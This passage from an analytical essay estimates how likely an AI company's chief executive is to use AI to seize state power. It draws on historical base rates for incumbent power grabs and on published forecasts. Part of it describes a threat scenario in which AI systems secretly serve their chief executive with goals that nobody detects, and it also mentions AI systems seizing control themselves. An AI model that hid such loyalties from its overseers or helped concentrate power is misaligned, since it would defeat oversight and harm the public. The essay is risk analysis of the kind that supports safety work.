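Leaders who already govern have an easier task, because they only need to keep or extend their power. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) lists 495 cases from 1918 to 2019 in which a ruling leader significantly reduced the limits on their own power. The cases involved 279 leaders in 132 countries. A standard list of national leaders has 3,409 entries for 1875 to 2015, so very roughly 8% of leaders did this. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the list begins four decades earlier than the cases do.

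The *coups and autocoups* thesis covers a narrower group of leaders, those who tried to stay in office beyond their original term. It finds 110 attempts from 1945 to 2024, of which 87 (79%) succeeded. Its statistical analysis includes 1,028 leaders and 102 attempts, which suggests about one leader in ten tries. Attempts were much more likely in regimes built around one person than in democracies.

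The share is far higher among leaders who had to choose whether to give up power. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* studied 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their final permitted term tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did.

| Group | Share who tried | Share of attempts that succeeded |
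|---|---|---|
| Officers and officials who could lead a coup, since 1950 | About 4% of countries a year; unknown per person | About 50% |
| National leaders, since 1945 | About 10% tried to outstay their term | 79% |
| Presidents who reached their term limit, since 2000 | About 33% | About 67% |

The last two rows concern similar conduct, though the periods and definitions differ. Many leaders lose an election, die or resign before a term limit affects them, so counting all leaders understates how often leaders try to stay once they reach the limit. Similarly, a low rate of misconduct among all company heads could hide a much higher rate among the few who have the opportunity.

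But a third would be a poor estimate for the head of an AI company, because presidents have spent their careers seeking political power and most of these attempts were much milder than a coup. None of the presidents since 2000 simply ignored the constitution. About two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it, and others relied on friendly courts or a loyal successor. Some of the changes were made through lawful procedures, and voters may have welcomed them. Many of the attempts would not count as a seizure of power in the sense used here.

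Baturo and Tolstrup include an even wider range of conduct, citing Viktor Orbán in Hungary, Xi Jinping in China and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela. All three already led their countries. An AI chief executive would first have to gain control of a state, which is a much bigger step than extending it. The coup data don't fit well either, because they involve people who held positions in the state below the top job and usually commanded soldiers.

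The data on incumbents are most useful for showing what stops them. About a third of the attempts to evade term limits failed, mostly because of widespread popular resistance. Only Colombia's constitutional court stopped one, and courts more often helped the president stay. In the thesis, all 14 attempts to abolish term limits succeeded, while only one of four attempts to reject an election result did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a power grab is harder to stop if it looks legal. The same may be true of an AI company that gains control over a government gradually, through contracts and appointments.

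### Published estimates for AI chief executives

The most direct estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, whose members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming that AI systems don't seize control for themselves. If the chance of such an AI takeover were 10%, the overall range would be 1.8% to 18%. It would be higher if it included small groups as well as individuals. The 2% to 20% range is for all AI chief executives combined, so if it were spread evenly over five leaders, it would be 0.4% to 4% per person.

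These are guesses by people who know the subject, not the results of a model. The project illustrates the danger with a scenario that makes four assumptions:

- Developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend.
- It remains difficult to check what goals a system has, so nobody notices that it serves the chief executive.
- One company has a commanding lead.
- Its chief executive is hungry for power and takes the opportunity.

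The project admits that the first two are in tension, because developers who can't check a system's goals will struggle to know whether they have instilled the right ones. It also says many safety researchers doubt the first, and it leaves readers to decide how plausible the fourth is. The evidence on fraud is relevant only to the fourth.

The probability that a chief executive seizes power depends on the chances of getting an opportunity, trying, and succeeding. If a third of leaders with the opportunity tried, as presidents did at their term limits, and 79% of attempts succeeded, as they did for leaders who outstayed their terms, an estimate of 20%, the top of the range, would require a 76% chance that a chief executive gets the opportunity. An estimate of 2% would require a chance of only about 8%. Both rates are probably too high for a company head, so the required chances of opportunity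 are probably higher. The top of the range therefore depends on AI making opportunities common, or making attempts more tempting or more successful than they have been for politicians.

In the 2025 interview with AXRP, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He thought some of the necessary conditions were likely, such as a few companies controlling superintelligent AI. He suggested a chance of roughly 40% for each of two less certain steps: that someone does something egregious before effective checks are in place, and that the plan works technically. Multiplying these gives 16%, and the other conditions bring it down towards 10%. He wondered whether the total should be higher because a president could also attempt such a coup, so his 10% is not an estimate for company heads alone. He considers the danger from heads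 of state especially large in countries that are already autocratic.

Surveys of experts cover broader outcomes than a seizure of political power. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. On average, the experts saw a more than 10% chance that the centralisation of power through AI would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic, as could the global collapse of democracy. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm under the same precautions, so they may have set a fairly low bar for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that the results summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

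Another panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gave a 5% chance that at least five of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. Some panelists thought rapid progress in AI would make this more likely by improving surveillance and censorship. A government could use those tools without help from an ambitious chief executive, so we can infer even less about company heads from this forecast.

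*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not enough to establish that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction would fail. For an AI chief executive, those means include the board, the company's own staff, rival companies, courts, the army and public protest. Anyone who gives an estimate near 20% must explain why nearly all of them would fail at once. Forethought answers that AI could make a leader less dependent on other people, but nobody has yet been able to test that.
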